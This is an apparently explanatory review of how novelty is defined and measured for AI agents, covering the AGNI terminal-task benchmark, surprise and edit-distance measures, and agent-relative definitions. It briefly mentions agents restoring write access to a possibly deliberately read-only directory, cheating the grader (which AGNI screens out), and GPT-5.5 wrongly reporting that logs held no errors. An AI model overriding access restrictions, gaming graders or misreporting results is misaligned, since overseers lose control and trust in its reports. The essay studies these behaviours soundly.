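To apply Balloch's classes, a tester must know the best solution, which is feasible on a small grid. But nobody knows the shortest series of commands a language model could use to repair software or train a model from the command line. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a solution that has already succeeded.

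A successful attempt *τ* in an environment *E* relies on a set of assumptions *A*(*τ*, *E*) that the instruction does not guarantee. A novelty changes *E* into *E*′ so that one of these assumptions no longer holds, but leaves the instruction and the grader the same.

In the example of the directory that becomes read-only, the broken assumption is that the agent can write there. Commands that worked before now return an error and create no file, and nobody has told the agent why. The agent recovers if it works out the cause, restores write access and saves the file, or if it completes the original task another way.

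A read-only directory may be an accident or a deliberate restriction, and an agent that restores write access succeeds in either case. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not show that the agents behave safely. They suggest that similar environments could test whether agents respect access boundaries.

### Which changes count

Their system, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses the language model GPT-5.5 to find and build the changes. GPT-5.5 first attempts each original task eight times, and the system discards any task it never solves. It then lists the assumptions behind the attempts, proposes changes that would break them, and writes the altered environments. A change has to pass four main checks:

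- A reference solution adapted to the new environment passes the grader, so the task is still possible.
- The original reference solution fails.
- GPT-5.5 solves the altered task at least once in eight new attempts.
- Every successful attempt responds to the change by altering its method, and no attempt tries to cheat the grader.

The definition refers to the agent's own successful attempt, but the second check uses a reference solution, which may rest on different assumptions from the agent's. The fourth check partly makes up for this by examining what GPT-5.5 did.

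Singh and colleagues sort assumptions and novelties into four dimensions. The examples come from their paper, but they do not assign each one to a dimension, and some could belong to two.

| Dimension | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the agent observes | A table of software releases repeats its header row, so a script counts one release too many |
| Control | How the agent can act | The usual command for running a program in the background refuses to start a server |
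| Constraints | What the agent may or can do | A directory is read-only |
| Dynamics | How the environment responds | A hidden setting adds a folder name to every file in an archive |

### Seven models on three sets of tasks

The final tests use three collections of command-line tasks, with 140 pairs of original and altered tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each of seven models attempted every task five times. The table gives success rates in per cent, first on the original tasks and then on the altered ones.

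| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
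| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Singh and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the adaptation gap. It averages 30.7 percentage points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. A small gap can reflect a low starting point. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 has a smaller gap than GPT-5.4-mini (14.3 points versus 29.3), but it lost a larger share of its successes (about two-thirds versus about two-fifths).

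When the instruction described the change, the models recovered much of the performance they had lost. For example, a model that fell from 90 to 60 per cent and rose to 81 with the description would have recovered 21 of the 30 lost points, or 70 per cent. On Endless Terminals, the models recovered 71.7 per cent of the loss on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 per cent individually. The remaining loss reflects the difficulty of doing the altered task even with the change described.

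GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised something unexpected in about 80 per cent of their attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 per cent and successfully changed its approach in 77.5 per cent. Grok-4.20 diagnosed the cause in 55.3 per cent and successfully changed its approach in 47.1 per cent. In one task the experimenters stored log files in a different text encoding, so ordinary searches for the word "ERROR" found nothing. In one attempt GPT-5.5 noticed the suspicious zero counts and searched again, but wrongly reported that the logs contained no such words. In another, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes and produced the right counts.

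More reasoning often helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5 per cent at its low reasoning setting to 61.9 per cent at its high one. Kimi-2.6, however, did best at the medium setting.

Training on tasks altered by AGNI also improved performance. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ordinary terminal tasks and another partly on altered ones. On new altered tasks from the same source, the second copy's success rate was 27.6 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for the first, and the two performed almost equally well on the original tasks. On TB-Lite the corresponding rise was only from 2.7 to 4.1 per cent. The second copy may have learned the kinds of changes AGNI makes to these tasks more than a general ability to adapt.

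### One model in every role

GPT-5.5 supplied the successful attempts, invented, programmed and checked the changes, and judged how realistic they were. It was also one of the seven models tested, and GPT-5.4-mini comes from the same developer. This could bias the comparison in either direction.

The changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 made, which should put it at a disadvantage. But the system also discarded every change that GPT-5.5 failed on eight times out of eight, so a change that only Kimi-2.6 could handle would never reach the test, while one that only GPT-5.5 could handle might. The results do not clearly favour GPT-5.5, which lost the smallest share of its successes on TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2 but a larger share than both Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Endless Terminals.

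Fixed scripts decided whether each attempt passed, so the success rates do not depend on GPT-5.5's judgment. The recognition and diagnosis figures rely on GPT-5.5's labels for the steps of every attempt, including its own. A second judge from another developer would make these figures more convincing.

The size of the gap depends partly on the test design. Singh and colleagues excluded changes after which the reference solution still works, and they sampled the test pairs to cover low, medium and high levels of added difficulty. A different mix of levels would have given a different average. The gap is useful for comparing models on changes chosen to cause trouble, but not for estimating how often ordinary software changes will make them fail.

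### A novelty for one attempt and not another

To check that the changes mattered to models other than GPT-5.5, the researchers counted how often each model used an altered component. Depending on the model, this happened in 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of attempts on altered tasks. At most 2.7 per cent of successful attempts avoided the component.

This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because an agent can use a component without relying on the broken assumption. An agent that checks the encoding of every file before reading it would use the altered logs without trouble. Its strategy never contained the assumption, so the change is not a novelty for that strategy under the definition.

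The same model can take different approaches in different attempts. In the server task, GPT-5.4-mini ran into the blocked command in two attempts and recovered in one of them by starting the server directly in the background. Had it begun that way, the block would not have affected it. Under this definition, novelty is therefore relative to a particular attempt, which is narrower than an agent's experience or knowledge. To report that a change was novel for a model, a tester would have to find the assumption in the model's own successful attempts at the original task.

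### Changes that the old solution survives

Balloch and AGNI classify the same changes to the grid world differently, because Balloch's classification is based on comparing best solutions and AGNI's on whether an existing solution still works.

| Change | Balloch's class | Does the old solution still work? |
|---|---|---|
| The door needs a second key | Barrier | No |
| The blue key replaces the yellow one | Delta | No |
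| The door is no longer locked | Shortcut | Yes, but a shorter one exists |

AGNI would keep the first two changes and reject the unlocked door. This suits its purpose, since Singh and colleagues want to know whether agents recover from failure. But it also means a model could do well on their tests without ever taking advantage of an improvement.

Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested something close to a shortcut novelty by placing complete solutions where agents could find them. On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, they read documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90 per cent of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7 per cent. Engländer attributes this to a lack of curiosity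 about unexpected information. Some agents may instead have treated a ready-made answer as cheating, which AGNI's checks would penalise. A faster tool or a newly available data file would be a better test, because an agent would have no reason to refuse it.

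## Measuring how novel something is

AGNI's changes either break an assumption or don't, and most of the other definitions are also binary. The unified framework calculates a score but then uses a threshold to turn it into a yes or no. Some researchers have instead proposed quantities, such as how improbable an observation is, how much of its model an agent must rewrite, or how many observations it needs before it can reject everything it believed.

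### Novelty and surprise

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* that psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists often confuse novelty with surprise. In their account, an observation is novel if nothing in the agent's memory is close enough to it, and surprising if it differs from what the agent predicted. An agent must search its memory to detect novelty, but it only needs to compare a prediction with the outcome to detect surprise.

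Surprise without novelty is common. For example, a locked car door is familiar, but it surprises a driver who has just pressed the unlock button. In some experiments on the brain's response to "novelty", participants hear a series of simple tones and then the moo of a cow. Barto and colleagues point out that the participants have heard cows before, so these experiments measure surprise.

Novelty without surprise is harder to find. Barto and colleagues suspect that the two may always occur together, because an agent that constantly makes predictions will have predicted something other than the new thing. *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-creativity* (2018) gives a possible counterexample. Suppose all the points an agent has met lie on the curve *y* = *x*², with *x* between −2 and 2, and the next point is (10, 100). It is at least 96 units from every earlier point, so a distance-based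 measure rates it as very novel. But an agent that has learned the curve predicts *y* = 100 at *x* = 10, so its prediction error is zero. The example works only if the agent made no prediction about *x*. According to the same paper, the distinction between novelty and surprise is less deep than it looks, since being far from all earlier points amounts to having a low probability under a crude model that considers only distance.

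Barto and colleagues object to the common machine learning practice of treating improbable inputs as novel. Something that happened once, long ago, may be very improbable but still vividly familiar. By their standard, the three-dimensional CartPole agent was detecting surprise rather than novelty, because it looked for improbable values.

There are two main ways to measure surprise in bits. Surprisal is −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability the agent gave to what it observed. Bayesian surprise, which Barto and colleagues take from Itti and Baldi, is the amount by which the observation changes the agent's beliefs:

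Bayesian surprise = sum over models *M* of *P*(*M* | *D*) × log₂ [*P*(*M* | *D*) ÷ *P*(*M*)]

*P*(*M*) is the agent's belief in a model before seeing the data *D*, and *P*(*M* | *D*) is its belief afterwards. The two measures can rank observations in opposite orders. Suppose a CartPole agent has two models, one with normal gravity and one with strong gravity, and considers them equally likely.

| Observation | Probability under normal gravity | Probability under strong gravity | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
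|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 0.001 | 0.5 | 2 bits | 0.98 bits |

Observation B almost convinces the agent that gravity is strong. Observation A has zero Bayesian surprise because it doesn't help the agent choose between the models, although it might mean that both models are wrong.

High surprisal does not prove this either. Barto and colleagues give the usual example of a television screen showing random noise. Every frame is extremely improbable because there are so many possible patterns, but a viewer soon learns to expect noise and gets bored. To find out whether its models are wrong, an agent has to compare the surprisal of its observations with the surprisal those models predict.

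### How much of the model must change

*Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (Alspector, 2021), written for SAIL-ON, treats novelty and surprise as the same mechanism, a mismatch between what an agent expects and what it observes. A live fish in a desert is a surprise rather than a novelty only because the agent remembers encountering fish before. Alspector measures how much the agent must edit its model of the world after such a mismatch, and proposes this as an estimate of how hard the change is to adapt to.

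The idea starts from a quantity that Alspector adapts from François Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. Let *K*(*a* | *b*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when given *b*. The difficulty of a change is then *K*(new solution | old solution) ÷ *K*(new solution), which runs from 0, when the old solution already contains the new one, to 1, when it is no help. No program can calculate *K* in general, so Alspector substitutes the lengths of compressed representations:

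RED = (*C*post − *C*pretr) ÷ *C*post

RED stands for representation edit distance. *C*post is the length of the agent's representation after it has adapted, and *C*pretr is the length of the same representation without the newly learned parts.

Suppose an agent in a grid world stores ten facts, such as "the yellow key opens the door", and each fact takes 10 bits. Its representation is then 100 bits long, and it already includes a blue key.

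| Change | Length afterwards | Newly learned | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door needs the blue key as well as the yellow one | 110 bits | 10 bits | 9% |
| The door needs the blue key instead | 100 bits | 10 bits | 10% |
| The door is no longer locked, so the agent deletes a fact | 90 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

RED gives the first two changes nearly the same score, though only the first makes the task longer. The unlocked door scores zero because RED counts additions but not deletions. Alspector mentions subtracting the old length from the new as a possible way to calculate the edits. With that method, the second change would score zero and the third would score below zero.

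The score also depends on how the agent stores its knowledge. If a CartPole agent's model stores gravity as a 16-bit number, a rise from 9.8 to 11 and a rise from 9.8 to 30 both replace 16 bits, so RED is the same for both. A steady sideways force requires 16 bits if the model already has an entry for it, set to zero, and more if the agent has to add a new term to its equations. Alspector asks for a nearly optimal representation, which would narrow the choice of representations but still leave some.

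Alspector estimates the difficulty for a particular agent by dividing RED by the sum of the agent's prior knowledge and relevant experience. In one of the paper's examples, a drug company that already has vaccine technology needs only a single look at the shape of a new virus variant. The printed formula for prior knowledge seems to be the wrong way round. The original definition gives 1 to an agent that can already solve the task and 0 to one that knows nothing useful. The practical version is (*C*post − *C*pre) ÷ *C*post, where *C*pre is the length of everything the agent knew before. In the first row of the table, an agent that lacks one fact out of eleven should score 91 per cent, but this formula gives 9 per cent.

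Alspector calls the paper's examples "notional" and leaves experiments to future work, so nobody can yet say whether a higher RED predicts slower adaptation.

### Rejecting every hypothesis

RED applies once an agent has adapted. In a 2025 paper on identifying information, Prijatelj and colleagues ask how many observations an agent needs to tell that its model is wrong. Their predictor has a set of hypotheses, each a program that could have generated the observations. It identifies the source if it verifies one hypothesis, and finds a novelty if it rejects them all.

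In the simplest case, each hypothesis is a string of symbols. If the known strings are 0101 and 0011 and the observed string is 0110, the first symbol fits both, the second rules out 0011, and the third rules out 0101, so the predictor has found a novelty after three symbols. Prijatelj and colleagues calculate how long this takes for one known string if the predictor checks the symbols in random order. If two strings of ten symbols differ in two places, the chance of finding a difference within three checks is 53 per cent. If they differ in five places, it is 92 per cent. Novelty therefore takes longer to detect on average when the strings differ in fewer places, although in these examples one difference is enough to establish it.

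Most real observations involve chance, so no single one rules a hypothesis out. A predictor that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will settle on the best hypothesis it has, even if none is right. For example, an agent that considers only gravities of 8, 9.8 and 12 would probably become almost certain of 12 if the true value were 15, so its confidence would not reveal the mistake.

Prijatelj and colleagues therefore also check whether the observations are typical of the hypothesis, meaning that their surprisal is close to the value expected under the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The expected surprisal of 100 tosses is then about 47 bits. A run with 50 heads has a surprisal of about 174 bits, so it is far too improbable to be typical. A run of 100 heads has a surprisal of only 15 bits, so it is too probable to be typical, and it suggests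 that the coin favours heads even more strongly.

The main result on novelty, which Prijatelj and colleagues call probable exhaustive falsification, makes these assumptions:

- The set of hypotheses is finite, and each has a finite description.
- The true source also has a finite description but is not in the set.
- The source is stationary, so its statistics do not change over time, and ergodic, so that one long enough run reveals them.
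- The predictor accepts some risk of error, which a threshold *q* above zero sets.

The theorem then states that the number of observations needed to reject every hypothesis has a finite mean, variance and higher moments, and that these determine its distribution. If this is right, a predictor whose hypotheses are all wrong will reject them all after a finite number of observations.

The theorem appears to need the further assumption that the true source differs from every hypothesis by more than a tolerance of −log₂ *q* bits. Besides the surprisal check, Prijatelj and colleagues describe a test that compares the observed frequencies with those the hypothesis predicts, and rejects the hypothesis if the difference exceeds this tolerance. Suppose the only hypothesis is a fair coin, the real coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and *q* is 0.9. If one measures the difference per toss, it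 is about 0.03 bits and the tolerance is about 0.15, so after the first few tosses the predictor would probably go on accepting the fair coin for ever.

They call this test equivalent to the check on surprisal, but the two can give different results for a fair coin. Every sequence of 100 fair tosses has a surprisal of exactly 100 bits, so the surprisal check can never reject a fair coin, even after 100 heads in a row. The comparison of frequencies easily rejects a fair coin in that case.

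The formula for the expected number of observations, *t*, also gives no value for *t* when observations are independent and the hypothesis is fixed. It places *t* between two limits, each equal to the expected surprisal of the whole sequence divided by an amount per observation. In this case, that surprisal is itself proportional to *t*, so *t* cancels.

A companion theorem covers independent observations when the true source is in the set. The average number of observations until one hypothesis reaches a chosen probability is again finite. For comparison, Prijatelj and colleagues quote a standard upper limit for finite sets, log(*n* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ÷ *ε*, where *n* is the number of hypotheses, *p* the required certainty and *ε* the accepted error. With 95 per cent certainty and 10 per cent error, the limit is 77 observations for 100 hypotheses and 83 for 200. They object that this limit reflects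 the number of hypotheses but not how similar they are or how plausible they were at the start.

Two restrictions matter most for an agent that acts. First, the theory assumes that the predictor's outputs do not affect what it observes, but each push in CartPole changes what the agent observes next. Second, the theorem requires a stationary source, and a source whose rules change halfway through is not stationary. The theorem therefore does not directly cover Senator's mid-game rule changes, although it might apply to the play after the change. The theory also does not cover how the predictor learns a new hypothesis after rejecting all the existing ones, which is left to later work.

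### Complexity and difficulty

Measuring a change is not enough to predict how hard it will be for an agent to handle, because that also depends on the task and the agent. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* accounts for this by dividing a domain's complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whether or not an agent is present, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent. The intrinsic part covers the environment (its objects, other agents, relations and rules) and the possible ways of completing the task. The extrinsic part covers how the agent's performance is scored, its possible goals and plans, and its physical and mental skills.

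The paper's examples show that a more complex environment does not always make a task harder, and that the same obstacle can matter to one agent but not another. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, because it adds a new class of object, but makes the task easier if the boulder blocks a wrong turning. A self-driving car is in a far more complex environment than a chess program, but its task is much easier if it only has to move forward one yard. A big rock in the way matters to a robot vacuum cleaner but not to a robot bulldozer.

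The examples affect the other measures too. The boulder would raise RED, because the agent has something to add to its model. It could also cause a lot of surprise, even though the agent would reach the goal sooner.

A complex domain can also make a measure of surprise useless. The same paper describes an underwater vehicle built in a simulator, where any change in its sensor readings meant a real change in its surroundings. In the sea, many different readings could indicate the same situation. An agent like this constantly reports discrepancies and makes new plans, and can freeze or drift off course. Nearly all of the discrepancies were irrelevant to the vehicle's task, and the designers solved the problem by grouping the readings into broader categories before the planner received them.

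The paper proposes estimating complexity from the number of possible states and actions, the rarity of successful paths, and the variety of situations that need different responses. Doctor and colleagues later applied three such measures to case studies. The 2022 paper leaves open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average.

### Which measures researchers have computed

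The 2022 paper reports one measurement on a learning agent. Researchers trained neural networks on CartPole under one value of gravity, tested them under another, and recorded how many layers a network needed to keep the pole up for 100 or 200 seconds. Stronger gravity generally required more layers, and weaker gravity had less effect. The agent that Boult and colleagues tested, which looked one step ahead using the wrong gravity, did not need to change, so the number of layers measures how difficult the new gravity is for only one kind of agent.

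Measures of distance and prediction error have been used the longest, and the CartPole dissimilarity measure is one of them. *Novelty is not surprise* computed novelty and surprise separately for people making a sequence of decisions. Surprise was how unexpected the next state was, given the current state and the chosen action, and novelty was how rarely that state had occurred. People used surprise to adjust how fast they learned and novelty to decide where to explore, and both quantities helped explain their brain signals. By these definitions, stronger gravity in CartPole could produce surprise without novelty, because each state may be familiar even though the transitions between states are not.

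*Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020) scores novelty by the distance between states in a representation that the agent learns. Training penalises the agent if two consecutive states are more than a fixed distance apart. If the agent satisfies this exactly, a state ten times that distance away is at least ten steps away. Raw distances between camera images don't give such a minimum.

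*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) applied several measures to language-model agents working on machine-learning tasks. It converted each attempt into a list of numbers and measured its distance from the nearest earlier attempt, its distance from the centre of the earlier attempts, and its average distance from them. It also tried an edit cost, based on the edits needed to add the attempt to a network that links similar attempts. Attempts with many links, which are the most like earlier work, scored high on this measure, and the paper concludes that the edit cost as calculated captured the wrong notion of novelty. The result shows that a count of edits can rise as attempts become more like earlier ones, though this measure differs from RED, which nobody appears to have tested.

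## Is novelty in the world or relative to the agent?

Novelty scores differ in what they compare. The CartPole dissimilarity measure compares one world with another, while Alspector's representation edit distance compares an agent's model before and after it adapts. Molineaux and colleagues divide definitions of novelty in much the same way. They call their own definition environment-based, because it compares two environments, and they call those of the unified framework and the Tufts researchers agent-based.

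The distinction between novelty in the world and novelty relative to the agent is useful but too coarse. "Relative to the agent" can mean relative to what the agent has met, what it knows or what it is doing, and the same event can be novel in one of these senses but not in another.

### Four things "novel" can mean

Chadwick and colleagues list several things that surprised NATO forces during the bombing of Serbia in 1999, including Serbian missile units that controlled their radar emissions. The Serbian crews presumably did not find their own tactic novel. Someone who says that it was novel could mean any of these things:

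- Conditions had changed. An observer could compare the air defences before and after the crews adopted the tactic, without asking who knew about it.
- NATO's pilots had not met it. A historian with complete mission records could check this, whatever the pilots remembered.
- NATO's planners did not know about it and could not work it out from what they knew.
- NATO's plans would fail because of it. A plan to find launchers by their radar signals would fail, but a plan that used photographs might not.

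These claims can be true separately. The planners might have read about a tactic that no pilot had encountered, or the pilots might have encountered a tactic years earlier and forgotten it. The table lists the main proposals under the four positions.

| Novelty as | What a tester has to know | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A difference between environments | Both environments | Langley's transformations, T-SAL, the SAIL-ON levels |
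| A relation to the agent's history, judged from outside | Everything relevant that the agent has met | World and observation novelty in the unified framework, open-set recognition (where the history is the list of training classes) |
| A relation to the agent's knowledge | What the agent remembers, assumes or can infer | SAIL-ON's definition by the agent's assumptions, the Tufts formula, impasses in Soar, the rejected hypotheses of Prijatelj and colleagues, Barto's comparison with memory, Alspector's edit distance |
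| A relation to a strategy or task | Which solutions work | AGNI's broken assumptions, Balloch's barriers and shortcuts |

A few proposals don't fit neatly on either side. Agent novelty in the unified framework depends on the agent's own judgment, so it belongs with the definitions based on knowledge, but the agent cannot be wrong about it. Dannenhauer and colleagues define novelty as a difference between environments that the agent's senses and actions can reveal. Balloch defines novelty as a change of environment and uses solutions only to classify the changes. His classes depend on the best possible solution, not the one a particular agent has found, so they are relative to a task but not to an agent.

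Goel and colleagues allow that an agent may have received knowledge in advance, so it can know about things it has never encountered. If an engineer gives a robot a rule about fire, the first fire it encounters is new to its history but not to its knowledge. People easily confuse history with knowledge because agents usually know about what they have encountered.

### Four test cases

All four cases use a CartPole agent that looks one step ahead with fixed constants. In the first, the force of its push rises from 10 to 12, which does not lower its score. In the second, the pole on another cart gets longer, but the agent cannot observe that cart, and it never affects the agent's own cart. In the third, a transmission error corrupts one reading, but the cart and pole behave as before.

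The last case is a gust of wind that has always been possible. Suppose the simulator produces one every 10,000 steps on average. After 20 full attempts of 500 steps, there is a 37 per cent chance that an agent has never met one. The table covers an agent that meets its first gust after those attempts.

| Case | Difference between environments (T-SAL) | History (world novelty) | Knowledge (Tufts formula) | Strategy (AGNI) |
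|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger push, no cost | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent's model fixes the force at 10 | No |
| Change in an unobserved cart | Yes | Yes, but not an observation novelty | Only if the agent can represent a second cart | No |
| Sensor glitch, same world | No | No, but it can be an observation novelty | In practice yes, if the agent cannot account for the reading | Only if a working solution relied on correct readings |
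| First meeting with a rare gust | No | Yes | Yes, unless the agent knows that gusts can occur | No |

#### The stronger push

These accounts differ on whether a change that requires no response counts as novel. Singh and colleagues discard changes that leave the original solution working, and a Soar agent would reach no impasse. The unified framework and the Tufts classification count the change as novel but then label it managed or a nuisance. On all four accounts, this agent can ignore the stronger push.

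#### The unobserved cart

Under the unified framework, the longer pole is an imperceptible world novelty. Boult and colleagues add that if the agent's task includes reporting novelties, the hidden cart also becomes a nuisance, because the agent loses marks for missing something it could not observe.

The Tufts formula gives a stranger result, because it identifies what the agent does not know, whether or not the world has changed. An agent whose language includes carts and pole lengths can express the sentence "there is a second cart with a pole of length 2" but cannot derive it, so the second cart satisfies the formula. But the agent could not derive the pole's old length either, so the cart was already a novelty before anything changed.

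#### The sensor glitch

Those who define novelty as a change in the environment disagree about this case because they draw its boundary differently. T-SAL cannot describe observations, so its descriptions before and after the glitch are identical. Langley's scheme includes the processes that produce perceptions, and Balloch counts the agent's sensors as part of the environment, so a lasting fault would be a change under both.

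The Tufts formula also has trouble here because it covers only representations of some aspect of the environment's state, and a corrupted reading represents none. The agent cannot apply that restriction because it has only the reading. Its detector would probably flag the glitch as novel, and an outside judge would have to decide whether that was a false alarm.

#### The rare gust

T-SAL lets a designer give an event a frequency, so the gust is part of the environment's description from the start and would be a novelty only if the designer changed its frequency or effects. Molineaux and colleagues include a similar example, Mudworld, in which rovers cross a grid where each square has a 30 per cent chance of being muddy, and mud roughly halves their speed. A rover that has crossed four squares has a 24 per cent chance of having met no mud, so its next square may be a world novelty for it but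 not for the other rovers in the same environment.

The military researchers made the same distinction when they designed their tests. Their simulator varies every battle to imitate the messiness of real operations. Chadwick and colleagues write that novelties are also a type of variation, "the only difference being novelties are introduced after a given battle". An event that could have happened in the first battle is therefore ordinary variation, even if the agent first encounters it in the last one.

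The agent does not know when the tester changes the world, so when a gust first hits the cart, the agent cannot tell whether gusts were always possible or have just become possible. It could only estimate how often gusts occur and compare that with how many it had met before. A tester who marks the agent's alarm as false because gusts were always possible is judging the agent on information it could not have had.

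### Two agents, one test

The main argument for the environment-based view, which Molineaux and colleagues raised against the unified framework, is that a tester can give two agents the same novelty only if novelty does not depend on the agents' pasts.

In an invented example, a tester tries ten new values of gravity on two CartPole agents. Agent A has trained only under normal gravity. Agent B has also trained under the six mildest of the ten values. Agent A keeps the pole up under four of the six milder values and one of the four extreme ones. Agent B keeps it up under all six milder values and one extreme one.

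| Values the tester counts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 50% | 70% |
| Only those new to that agent | 50% | 25% |
| Only those new to both | 25% | 25% |

If the tester scores each agent only on values that were new to it, B appears worse, but only because its remaining tests were the hardest. B does better on all ten values, and that result fairly compares the agents' overall performance but not how they handle the unfamiliar. To compare that, the tester can use only the values new to both agents, which requires knowing both agents' histories.

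Defining novelty by what an agent knows is also difficult because agents represent the world differently. One agent may store gravity as a number and another only implicitly in the weights of a neural network. Molineaux and colleagues argue that agent-based definitions therefore cannot describe how challenges differ in a way that applies across agents. "Gravity is now 11" describes a change that both agents face, even if neither could express it.

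Agent-relative definitions still allow comparison between agents, because a tester can define novelty relative to one agent and give the resulting changes to all the others. Singh and colleagues do this in effect when they use GPT-5.5's attempts to design changes for all seven models, but some changes may not be novel for the other models.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also wants to compare systems fairly, but by taking their prior knowledge and experience into account. He argues that skill at a task depends heavily on both, so developers with unlimited training data can "buy" as much skill as they like. If agent B's developers had trained it on all ten values of gravity, it might have scored 100 per cent on the same test. That score would be correct, but it would be almost no evidence of the agent's ability to adapt.

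### What two environments leave out

The main argument for the agent-relative view is that a difference between environments does not show how prepared an agent is. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a mass spectrometer may be novel to a diabetes patient but not to the doctor who uses it. The machine changes the clinic in the same way for both people, so predicting which of them will need help requires knowing something about them. Goel and colleagues conclude that novelty is "intrinsically agent-relative".

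The environment-based definition also gives no way to tell from the descriptions of two environments which one is normal, a gap that Molineaux and colleagues do not discuss. T-SAL can turn CartPole with a gravity of 9.8 into CartPole with a gravity of 11, or the reverse. People call the version with a gravity of 11 novel because agents usually train with a gravity of 9.8.

A tester can be wrong about which environment is familiar to an agent. The Tufts agent expected a fence around the crafting table, so a tester who assumed that the fenced world was the novel one would have the test backwards. The environment-based definition describes a change without referring to any agent's past, but a tester still relies on the agents' shared past to decide which environment should come first.

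An environment theorist could reply that time settles the matter, since the world was one way and then became another. This reply doesn't work for T-SAL's definition, which deliberately leaves out time, or for an agent that a company moves to a new site where nothing has changed for years.

### New to the system or to its developers

Developers' knowledge can prepare an agent for situations it has never encountered. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered, from developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

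Suppose a programmer who knows that fences may appear writes a rule for breaking through them. The first fence is new to the agent, so breaking through it counts as system-centric generalisation, but not as developer-aware generalisation, because the programmer solved the problem in advance. Chollet cites an old definition of AI that includes both conditions, describing machines that do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

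SAIL-ON tried to meet the stricter condition by concealing novelties from the agents' developers, but the developers could still prepare for general kinds of change. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that designers must anticipate novelties to some extent, since an agent needs some initial categories. For example, an agent with a category for other actors is better prepared for a new trader than one with categories only for objects, even if its designers never imagined that trader.

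The training text of a large language model includes far more than any developer has read, so a change can surprise everyone at the company and still resemble something in that text. A tester therefore cannot infer from the developers' surprise that the model is unprepared.

### A parallel in creativity research

Creativity researchers had a similar dispute much earlier. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished psychological from historical creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A pupil who rediscovers a theorem without help is creative only in the psychological sense.

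Both of Boden's kinds of creativity depend on a history, either of a single mind or of everyone, so her distinction does not quite match the one between agent-relative and environment-based novelty. The closest equivalent to historical creativity for artificial agents would be a change that no agent in a test has met, such as the four extreme values of gravity. Such a change is equally novel to every agent in the test, but its novelty still depends on their pasts.

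Molineaux and colleagues cite Geraint Wiggins's formal version of Boden's theory as a precedent for defining novelty independently of any agent's experience. Wiggins's 2006 definition supports them only in part. He says an artefact's novelty arises from the "prior non-existence of like or identical artefacts in the context" where someone produces it. This definition does not refer to anybody's mind, but it depends on time, which T-SAL leaves out, and on a context that somebody has to choose. A tune may be novel in the context of one composer's work but not in the context of all music.

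Wiggins's later paper with Espírito Santo and Cardoso, *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024), makes the dependence on experience explicit. It uses formal learning theory, which studies what a learner could in principle work out from an endless series of examples. In the paper's example, a customer keeps naming songs that belong to a genre called "grey music", and a record-shop assistant tries to work out what the genre is. The assistant may revise his hypothesis after each song.

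They write σ for the list of songs so far, *I*σ for the set of songs in it, and *M*(σ) for the assistant's hypothesis. Two definitions follow for a further song *a*:

- *a* is novel if *a* ∉ *I*σ, so the assistant has not heard it from the customer before.
- *a* is transformative if *M*(σ followed by *a*) ≠ *M*(σ), so hearing it changes the assistant's hypothesis.

For Espírito Santo and colleagues, novelty is a relation to history, while transformativeness concerns what the agent believes. They prove that neither implies the other. An assistant who never changes his mind will hear novel songs that are not transformative. So will a good learner who has correctly identified a genre with infinitely many songs, because he will keep hearing new ones without needing to revise his hypothesis.

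A repeated song can also be transformative. If the assistant attaches a degree of confidence to his hypothesis, a familiar song that fits it may raise his confidence, which changes the hypothesis as he states it. But if a learner's hypothesis depends only on the set of songs heard, and not on their order or repetition, only a novel song can be transformative.

In CartPole, a single unexpected shift to the right could be noise, but a hundred identical shifts suggest a steady sideways force. The hundredth shift is not novel relative to the agent's history, yet it may be the one that leads the agent to revise its model. An agent that remembered only which readings had occurred, and not how often, could not learn from the repetition.

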